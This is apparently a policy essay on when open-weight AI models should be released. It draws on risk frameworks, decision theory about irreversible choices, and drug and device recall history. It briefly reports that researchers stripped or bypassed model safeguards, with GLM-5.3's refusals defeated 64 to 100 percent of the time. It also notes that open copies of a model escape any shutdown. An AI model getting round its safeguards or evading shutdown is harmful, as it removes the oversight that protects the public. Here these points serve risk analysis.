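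*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this position. It adapts an existing set of risk rules to open-weight models whose abilities approach those of the best models anywhere. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. The other three work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes powerful open models, the GLM series. Developers are not required to follow the framework.

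### Why the same ability crosses the line sooner

The framework keeps the red lines and yellow lines from the earlier rules. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and yellow lines are warning signs that call for stronger precautions. The developer considers four dimensions together to decide how much margin an open model needs.

The deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including the rules and oversight that apply there. A provider can enforce the same conditions on everyone who uses its hosted model, but the developer of a downloadable model will not know whether a hospital, a bank or a criminal is running a copy.

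The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on published tricks to organizations with resources like the developer's. Publishing the weights gives the model to all of them at once. A professional team can also strip out the safeguards and post the modified model for people who could not have done it themselves.

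Enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards. For an open model, the relevant figure is the most a well-resourced team could get from the weights by fine-tuning.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. For instance, a model that can design a pathogen poses less of a threat if companies that make DNA to order check every request for dangerous sequences.

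Environment, threats and capability determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger a society can absorb. Suppose 1,000 people would try to use a model for hacking, and a provider hosting it would stop all but 50 of them. If defenders can cope with 200 attackers, the model is tolerable when hosted but not when open. If better defenses let them cope with 1,500, the same model is tolerable either way.

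The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold for open models should be. It requires an overall judgment, on the understanding that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Developers also risk counting the same danger twice. A developer that tests a model with its safeguards removed has already allowed for their removal, so any further lowering of the threshold should reflect only the larger number of users and the lack of monitoring.

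Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. This omission is debatable, because a provider could shut down a hosted model that started acting against people's wishes, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open one.

### Green, yellow and red

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. The developer may release a green model with open weights if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards or fine-tunes it for harm. A red model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones its release until the model has been reassessed.

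Open and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone. A developer can manage a yellow hosted model with identity checks, filters and monitoring, but for an open model, yellow means a restricted or staged release.

Suppose a company tests a new model, Heron, on 100 simulated break-ins to hospital networks. The company rates a hosted model yellow at 50 successes and red at 80, and an open model yellow at 30 and red at 60. Heron succeeds 10 times with its safeguards on, and 45 times after a skilled team has removed its refusals and trained it further.

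Heron is green as a hosted model, because the provider controls the safeguards and its score of 10 is well below the yellow line of 50. It is yellow as an open model, because an attacker with the weights could raise its score to 45, above the stricter line of 30. The company therefore hosts Heron and lets only a few security firms and makers of hospital software download it. Over six months, these firms find and repair hundreds of flaws. The company decides that hospitals can now withstand more and raises the yellow line for open models to 50. Heron still scores 45 as an open model, but that is now green, so the company publishes the weights.

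This may have been a sensible decision, or the company may have changed the threshold because it wanted to publish. The framework lets thresholds rise as defenses improve, which makes sense, but a developer in a hurry could also use that rule to justify raising them.

### When a published model turns red

A year later, somebody builds better hacking tools around Heron, and a downloaded copy succeeds 65 times. Heron is now red, but its release can no longer be suspended. For this case, Tse and colleagues say only that the response must shift to the "ecosystem," meaning everyone else who handles or is exposed to the model.

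Their advice on monitoring and mitigation suggests what that could involve. Sites that distribute models could check who downloads Heron and watch for altered versions. Researchers could use hidden marks in the weights to trace those versions to the original. Providers of similar hosted models could report the misuse they see, since people with private copies are probably trying the same things. Defenders could use the warning to strengthen whatever Heron is good at attacking.

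These measures might slow Heron's spread and reduce the damage, but they would not disable a copy that a criminal already has. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove the hidden marks with some effort, and that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. The framework therefore depends almost entirely on making the right decision before publication.

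### How long the steps have to last

A staged release helps only if defenders use the time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. They gain a head start only if they finish putting protections in place before the weights become public and before attackers get a comparable tool elsewhere. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the period lasts τ years, the chance of a head start is

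μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95, so attackers take a little over a year on average. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so μ is 4. A two-week delay then gives defenders a 14 percent chance of a head start, a three-month delay gives 57 percent, and a six-month delay gives 74 percent. Waiting longer adds little, because even an unlimited delay gives only 81 percent.

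In the model, withholding weights can also delay defenders more than some attackers. Spies and organized criminals may get a substitute faster than a small hospital can, by stealing a model or finding a foreign one. In the baseline, such attackers have a 61 percent chance of obtaining a substitute within a year, against 50 percent for ordinary defenders. Publishing immediately would therefore increase defenders' access more than these attackers', but it would increase access most for opportunists who have no other source. The baseline rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that hosting, a head start for defenders, and open release with or without safeguards can each be the best policy under some assumptions.

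### Earlier versions of the idea

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration leaned further toward openness in a July 2024 report, which advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict their weights immediately (NTIA 2024). NTIA's *Policy Approaches* explains that the agency had also considered restrictions, including a compulsory staged release, and simply accepting or promoting openness. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

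NTIA's *Recommendations* sets out three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crosses them. For each risk, the government would choose warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a list of possible responses. These could include offering the model only through a hosted service or, at the strictest, keeping it from the public entirely. The agency also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway," its term for the time between when a new ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open one. Restrictions work best during that time, because an ability may be impossible to remove once an open model has it.

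A year later, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposed tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. Most models would remain freely available. Credentialed researchers could apply to download a risky model with clear scientific value, much as they now apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a closed environment without receiving its weights.

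When the evidence is unclear, NTIA's proposal would let the release go ahead, because NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted a model. Özcan and colleagues would have the developer wait to open the model until there is credible evidence of safety. Concordia and Z.AI are closer to Özcan and colleagues. In their framework, they tell developers to take uncertainty about safeguards into account, but let them decide how much is too much.

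### What became of the NTIA recommendation

The government has kept up much of the monitoring. President Trump revoked the Biden executive order in January 2025, which removed one source of evidence that NTIA had pointed to. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested a series of Chinese open models, beginning no later than its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025.

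These tests give a rough estimate of how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, got a similar result on narrow hacking tasks. The lag may be even shorter in biology. Zhang notes that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

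Four months is not long to write a rule, and the government has done less to prepare to act on its findings. Its voluntary review exempts open models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August 2026 that they were considering including them. Because the review's rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it contains thresholds of the kind NTIA wanted, or what would happen if an open model crossed one.

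### Who sets the threshold

In practice, developers mostly set their own thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), even the European Union's code of practice for advanced models asks the companies that sign it to set and justify their own limits for each risk. Before the new framework appeared, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published safety policies for advanced models. The list did not include Z.AI or any other Chinese company.

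Özcan and colleagues give an example of companies using different standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek, meanwhile, published the weights of its R1 model, which scored higher overall than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common test existed to compare the two on that risk.

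They propose that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. This would reduce the conflict of interest, though specialists do not always agree. Özcan and colleagues compare two expert reports on AI and biological weapons, which both found that AI could not yet create such a weapon without skilled people. One report focused mainly on specialized biological design tools and the other on general language models, and their assessments of how urgent the danger was differed greatly.

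Thresholds are also harder to set because resilience varies from country to country. A threshold based on American or Chinese defenses could be too high for a country whose hospitals run old software, and people there would be exposed to the same published model.

A developer judging its own release also has reasons to be lenient, because it would bear only part of any harm. Z.AI has a lot to gain from publishing. Its shares closed 32.8 percent higher on the first trading day after it announced the full release of GLM-5.2, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, although the suspension of Anthropic's models at the same time probably contributed. The framework's example of a well-staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights the company held back for about two weeks of safety checks with selected partners.

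Z.AI's involvement does not make the framework wrong. A company that accepts a stricter standard for its own kind of product is giving something up, and its staff know how developers make these decisions. But the framework does not set its most important number, and the companies that would set it want to publish.

Outside auditors could help. Tse and colleagues recommend them for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and say that audits of open models need full access to the weights. But an auditor without a veto can only advise, so the developer is in effect certifying itself. If a government gave the auditor a veto, the scheme would become approval regulation for the riskiest open models. The middle position can therefore end up close to either of the others, depending on who makes the final decision on release.

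### How small risks add up

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little danger beyond what people can already do with existing tools. But each published model becomes one of those tools, which raises the baseline for the next comparison. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before making such comparisons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns that they could gradually lead to accepting more and more dangerous models.

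Suppose a rule permits any release that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack. Ten companies could each publish a model that adds 0.8 points, and all would comply while together adding 8 points. If society instead capped the total increase at 5 points, the first six models would add 4.8 and the seventh would have to wait. The seventh company could fairly complain that it was no more reckless than the other six. Risks do not always add up this way, since attackers may switch from an old model to a new one, and better defenses can lower the total.

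Better open models have been coming out in quick succession. GLM-5.2 was the open model most capable of hacking in June 2026, and CAISI later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had overtaken it. A developer that compares its new model only with the previous one will usually find a modest difference.

Tse and colleagues recognize the problem and ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend should change the threshold. But they also recommend lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones, which could make the problem worse. As closed models improve, an open model with a given ability falls further behind them and so qualifies for lighter checks, although it is as dangerous as before unless defenses have improved. Fixed red lines would prevent this only if the lighter checks could still show that a model had crossed one.

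No single developer is well placed to track the total, because it depends on what every other company has published and how well defenses are holding up. A government agency that monitored all open models, as NTIA proposed, could do this better. It would have to compare each new model with a fixed limit as well as with the model before it, and announce when the limit was near.

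## How much proof to require when a mistake cannot be corrected

A regulator with a veto can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a product that does harm, or block or delay one that would have done good. If it requires more proof, fewer harmful products will reach the public, but more useful ones will arrive late or never.

People notice harmful approvals more easily than harmful delays. If an approved drug injures someone, a doctor may report it and a newspaper may run the story, but if someone dies while a drug that could have helped them is awaiting approval, the family may never have heard of it. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious, while developers have a financial reason not to be cautious enough.

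Broader rules do not always reduce the chance that a regulator will miss a danger. Carpenter points out that if a law covers too many AI models, inspectors will give less attention to each and may overlook a real risk.

### What waiting is worth

Two economics papers published in 1974 explain how irreversibility should affect decisions made under uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner does not mind risk, because the calculation leaves out the possibility of deciding later, when more is known. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter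 in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, work through a version with two periods. For example, suppose a dam would earn 10 in its first year. After that, it has an 80 percent chance of earning another 60 and a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, because the flooded valley turns out to have been very valuable. Building now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 38 on average. But if the planner will know the valley's value in a year, waiting is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 on average, because the planner will build only if the dam would earn the 60.

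In general, if B is the benefit that waiting gives up, q the chance that the project is harmful and L the loss it would then cause, waiting is better when

q × L > B.

For the dam, q × L is 20 and B is 10. If the dam could earn 25 in its first year, the planner should build it immediately. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher did not oppose all irreversible actions. Irreversibility counts against a project, but the project's benefits can outweigh it. If engineers could cheaply remove the dam and restore the valley, L would be small and there would be little reason to wait.

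The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the extra caution as a premium. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he argues that this premium is often worthwhile because it keeps options open while new information comes in. A regulator has to decide how large the premium should be.

### The same test for two products

Suppose a good product is worth 100 units to society. A bad one does 400 units of harm if nobody can withdraw it and 40 if the maker can. One product in ten is bad. A test catches 80 percent of bad products and never blocks a good one, but the delay reduces a good product's value from 100 to 90.

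| | Irreversible release | Recallable product |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 86 |
| Test first | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 400 = 73 | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 80.2 |

Delay loses an average of 9 in both cases, because nine products in ten are good and each good product loses 10 when it is delayed. Testing avoids an average of 32 in harm if the release is irreversible, but only 3.2 if the maker can recall the product. Even a perfect test would not be worthwhile for the recallable product, because it would avoid at most 4 in harm on average.

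Even a fairly poor test can justify delaying the irreversible release. The test is worth the delay if it catches more than 22.5 percent of bad products, because 22.5 percent of the expected harm of 40 is 9, which equals the loss from the delay. This calculation does not measure how accurate tests of AI models are.

Real tests also raise false alarms. Society would lose the remaining 90 for each good product this test permanently blocked. Testing before an irreversible release would still be better than releasing at once as long as the test blocked fewer than about 28 percent of good products. A regulator that lets developers fix a problem and reapply can tolerate more false alarms, because each one then only lengthens the delay.

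By the time the test results are in, the delay has reduced a good product's value to 90. Using the same figures as before, an irreversible release is then worth approving only if the product has more than about an 82 percent chance of being good. For the recallable product, a chance of about 31 percent is enough. A regulator who thinks a product is 60 percent likely to be good should therefore approve it if the maker can recall it and refuse it otherwise.

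### What delay has cost in medicine

The harm from delay is an assumption in this example, but economists have tried to measure it for drugs. Before 1962, an American drug application normally took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the agency's approval. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. He blamed the law for most of the fall, and concluded that patients had lost much more from going without new drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones.

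Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that some of the missing drugs would have been near-copies of existing ones. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Drug research had become less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States, which suggests that the law was partly responsible.

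From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs through faster reviews had saved well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of their data.

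These studies are good evidence that slow approval can lead to deaths. They are weaker evidence for requiring less proof before a release that cannot be reversed, because the FDA could withdraw the drugs that turned out to be dangerous. If it could not have withdrawn them, faster reviews might have done more harm than good.

The harm from a delay also depends on how long a product stays useful. A drug may help patients for decades, but opponents of AI approval note that a model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. If a model is equally useful throughout a 12-month life, a delay of about five weeks removes 10 percent of its value. In the example, the test is worthwhile before an irreversible release unless the delay removes more than about 36 percent of a good product's value, which is a little over four months of such a model's life.

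### How much of the harm comes from this release

The example so far assumes that blocking a bad product prevents all the harm it would have done. But attackers who cannot get one AI model may use another. If only a share m of the harm is due to this particular release, the test avoids harm of 32 × m instead of 32, so it is worth its cost of 9 only if m is greater than about 0.28. If the test catches half of bad products instead of 80 percent, it is worth that cost only if m is above 0.45.

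This share is a release's marginal risk, which developers rarely measure well. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Delay also does less harm when similar products exist, because users waiting for one model can work with another. A developer who says that a release adds almost no risk because equivalent models are already available should expect it to add fewer benefits too.

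The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long attackers would otherwise have to wait. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, using its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete.

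Open models may be further behind in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that gap for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index. The two groups used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened.

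Some of these figures may be too low, because developers can train their models on published test questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

Suppose the developer of the best closed model is deciding whether to publish its weights. If it does not, someone else will probably publish a comparable model once the gap has passed, so publishing now makes the harm start sooner. If attackers would do damage at a steady rate for two years, until defenders caught up, a gap of four months makes m equal to 4/24, or 0.17, and the test in the example is not worth the delay. With a gap of seven months, m is 0.29, and the test is just worth it. AISI's range for hacking includes values on both sides of the threshold.

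The result changes if the damage is not steady. Attackers may do most of it in the first few months, before defenders have repaired their systems, which would make m larger. For a developer behind the leaders, m may be smaller, because another company could publish a similar open model within weeks.

Closed models already on sale reduce m only if attackers can use them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, but if its results are right, a closed model is a poor substitute for an open one for attackers, and the first open model with the same ability adds a lot of risk.

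Price matters as well as ability when comparing open and closed models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A criminal with a fixed budget could therefore make more than 40 times as many attempts with the open model.

Marginal risk also depends on whether a decision covers one release or all developers. Suppose five companies are about to publish equally dangerous models. Each release would make little difference on its own, because the other four companies would publish anyway. But a rule binding all five could prevent most of the harm. A regulator who assesses marginal risk separately for each company will underestimate what the rule can achieve, unless developers not covered by the rule would publish similar models.

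### When waiting does not help

A developer can publish withheld model weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. Withholding is therefore easier to correct, but the delay can still do permanent damage. For example, a patient may die waiting for a drug to be approved. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover if the cuts prove unnecessary, but warming during a delay may also be irreversible.

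Withholding an AI model could prevent a hospital from finding a flaw in its software before criminals do. If they steal patients' records, releasing the model afterwards will not make the records private again. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. If Papadatos is right, withholding a model harms defenders less than Delangue suggests, because many of them could not have used it in time.

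*Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a similar action may no longer be possible after a delay. For example, while an open model is under review, hospitals might sign long contracts with the provider of a closed one. Such losses count against delaying, and if they are large enough, testing first is the wrong choice even when the release is irreversible.

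A developer that delays a release for six months without studying the model will know no more about its dangers than before, but the delay might still give defenders time to repair their software.

The decision is harder when only the release itself can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out how much oil there is. Uncertainty then becomes a reason to start drilling. They agree with earlier critics that this strengthens the case for some development. How much development this justifies depends on what the company can learn from a small amount. If a few exploratory wells are enough to find out, the company can drill those and postpone the rest.

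Hosting an AI model before releasing its weights can serve the same purpose as the exploratory wells, because the provider can see how people use the model and still switch it off. But hosting will not reveal everything people would do with the weights, and publishing weights on a small scale is hard because one leaked copy can supply everyone. Researchers can also test likely modifications in private before the release. The more they learn from these tests, the weaker the argument that developers have to publish a model to learn about its risks.

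Option value may also matter less than the basic estimates of harm and benefit. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the value of waiting for information mattered much less than valuing the forests correctly. The example of the two products also depends heavily on the assumed harm of 400. If a bad irreversible release caused only 100 in harm, testing would avoid an average of 8 in harm but lose 9 through delay, so releasing the product at once would be better.

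## How drug, device and food law treats harm that a recall cannot undo

How much testing is worth doing before a release depends on what the tests can catch and what a recall can repair. Drug, device and food regulators have decades of experience with both, including many products whose harm a recall could only partly undo. A patient can stop taking a pill, but doctors cannot remove a gene therapy from the body. Removing an implant may be more dangerous than leaving it in place, and a recall cannot retrieve food that people have already eaten.

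### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug company first tests a drug on cells and animals to learn which doses are poisonous and which organs they damage. Before giving the drug to people in the United States, the company sends the FDA these results, its manufacturing details and a plan for the first trials. The agency has 30 days to review them. It can impose a clinical hold, which stops a trial from starting or continuing. The FDA's *Step 3*, an online guide to clinical research, describes three phases of trials before approval.

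| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and find less common side effects | 25 to 30% |

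By these figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

Trials add participants gradually so that a dangerous drug reaches few people before someone notices the harm. Phase 1 trials often limit exposure further by treating a few people at a time. In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose. If two or more patients at the same dose have severe reactions, the researchers stop raising the dose.

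In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, a few minutes apart. Within hours all six were critically ill with failing organs. They survived, some with lasting injuries. If the doctors had treated one man and waited until the next day, they would have spared the other five. European regulators later recommended such a wait when a drug is first given to people.

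In larger trials, an independent committee reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it under rules the researchers wrote beforehand. This protects the participants only if the damage stops when the treatment does. In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health was testing fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, on 15 patients. In the thirteenth week one patient's liver suddenly failed, and the researchers ended everyone's treatment. Seven patients nevertheless developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two needed transplants. The harm was limited because only 15 people had taken the drug.

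A company whose drug gets through phase 3 applies for approval. The FDA guide calls for data from two large, controlled trials. The agency's doctors, chemists and statisticians usually spend most of a year reviewing the evidence. If they approve the drug, the company may have to run further studies, and doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to an FDA database.

### What 3,000 patients cannot rule out

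Even a large phase 3 trial leaves rare harms undetected, and statisticians have a simple rule for how rare they have to be. If a drug causes liver failure in a share p of patients, the chance that a trial with n patients sees no cases at all is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean trial is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

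Under the rule of three, if a trial finds no cases of a harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, as many as 2,000 could suffer liver failure, and that would still be consistent with the trial.

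Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients. In practice the limit is often higher than it would be if every participant took the drug, because some receive a placebo. If only half of the 3,000 took the drug and none of them had the harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. Trials for rare diseases are much smaller. With 100 treated patients, a trial could miss a harm that affects 3 percent of people who take the drug.

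The rule also assumes that the harm appears before the trial ends, that researchers recognize it, and that later patients resemble the participants. Trials often exclude people who are very old, pregnant or taking many other medicines. The rule does not help with a harm that is common even without the drug. Among several thousand older people, some will have heart attacks whatever they take, so researchers cannot look for zero cases and must compare the number with that in a similar group not taking the drug.

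### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Its main advantage over older arthritis drugs was that it caused fewer stomach ulcers. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials before approval, and the agency saw no increase in heart attacks.

In a larger trial reported in 2000, about 0.4 percent of patients on a high dose of Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which would have made Vioxx look bad by comparison. The trial had no placebo group, which could have settled the matter. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

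Evidence of Vioxx's cardiovascular risk came from a Merck trial designed to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel from coming back. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people. Each year, 1.5 percent of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 0.78 percent on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

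That difference amounts to about one extra case a year for every 140 patients. A trial of 3,000 patients can show no cases of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. This harm was far more common, yet establishing it took more than five years. Doctors' reports helped little, because a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller. Surveillance is good at detecting unusual injuries, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy adult, but bad at detecting injuries that many people suffer anyway.

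The Vioxx withdrawal went about as well as a recall can. Pharmacies sent back their stock, patients switched to other painkillers, and the body clears the drug within days, but none of this could repair hearts that were already damaged. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. Unlike the harm, the withdrawal could be reversed. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 to let the drug return, although Merck never brought it back.

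In 2007, Congress responded to Vioxx and similar cases by letting the FDA order new studies and warnings after a drug was approved. Until then, the agency had to rely on the company to agree to them.

### Treatments that a patient receives once

Many gene therapies are a single infusion of modified viruses that carry a working gene into the patient's cells. FDA guidance recommends following trial participants for up to 15 years if the therapy inserts genes into their DNA or edits it, and for up to five years if it uses the type of virus least likely to insert itself into DNA.

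The main reason for the long period is cancer. An inserted gene can land next to one that controls cell growth and switch it on. In trials in Paris and London that began around 2000, doctors used gene therapy to treat 20 boys born without a working immune system. By 2008 five of them had developed leukemia, between two and six years after treatment, and one had died. Later therapies used viruses designed to be safer, but cancers have still occurred. The FDA approved Skysona in 2022 for a fatal brain disease in boys. By 2024 seven of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancers, the latest more than seven years after treatment. In 2025 the agency restricted the therapy to boys without a suitable stem cell donor.

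Follow-up lets doctors catch such a cancer early and warn the next family, but it cannot remove the gene. Waiting for 15 years of results before approval would give families better information, but most of the boys who needed Skysona in the meantime would die. The FDA therefore approves therapies like this while important safety evidence is still missing.

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, shows how that approach worked in a case where the harm appeared quickly. It is a single-dose gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that wastes the muscles. The FDA first approved it in June 2023 under accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign that a treatment will probably work and requires the company to confirm the benefit in a later trial. By mid-2024 Elevidys had full approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk, but its approval for those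 who could not walk still depended on confirming the benefit.

In 2025 three people died of acute liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapies. According to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025), two were young Duchenne patients who could not walk. The third was an adult in a trial of a different therapy that used the same kind of virus. Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. On 18 July, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments, but it refused. Three days later Sarepta (2025) announced a "voluntary" pause in US shipments, starting at the end of the next day.

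The full pause lasted about a week. Investigators from the FDA and Brazil concluded that the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy, and Sarepta began shipping again for patients who could walk (AABB, *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation*, 2025). In November the FDA (2025) limited the approval to patients who can walk and added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. It also told patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months after the infusion. The patients who died had gone into hospital less than two months after their infusions. Elevidys was still on sale in July 2026, though *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) describes its sales as declining.

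The FDA also used its 2007 powers to order Sarepta to study 200 patients and follow each for at least a year. Even if none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent by the rule of three.

Stopping the shipments did nothing for people who had already received Elevidys, because the treatment is irreversible. Most of them probably cannot try a better version later either, because the first infusion leaves antibodies that attack the virus if doctors use it again. But the pause could fully protect everyone who had not yet had the infusion, because each new patient needs a new dose that the company can decline to ship. The FDA could also keep Elevidys available to one group and withdraw it from another, because a hospital has to order every dose.

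A published AI model is different because the first download can be copied for every later user. It can also harm people who never had the chance to accept or refuse the risk, such as patients whose hospital records are stolen with its help. A Duchenne patient's family, by contrast, can weigh the danger of Elevidys against a disease that will otherwise kill him.

### Implants that are safer left in place

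An implant often stays in the patient after it is recalled. Under FDA rules, a recall can be a removal or a correction, such as a new warning or extra monitoring.

Pacemakers and defibrillators send electricity to the heart through thin wires called leads. Over the years scar tissue grows around the leads, so pulling out an old one can tear a vein or the heart. In the mid-1990s Telectronics recalled its Accufix pacemaker leads because a wire inside could break and pierce the heart. Surgeons removed many of them as a precaution, and more patients died from the removals than from the broken wires.

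Doctors had learned from this by October 2007, when Medtronic recalled Sprint Fidelis, a defibrillator lead that could fracture. About 268,000 of the leads were in patients worldwide. A fracture could cause painful, unnecessary shocks or prevent a needed one. Medtronic and its medical advisers recommended against removing leads that still worked. Doctors instead adjusted the defibrillators to check for early signs of a fracture, and Medtronic later wrote software that improved the warning.

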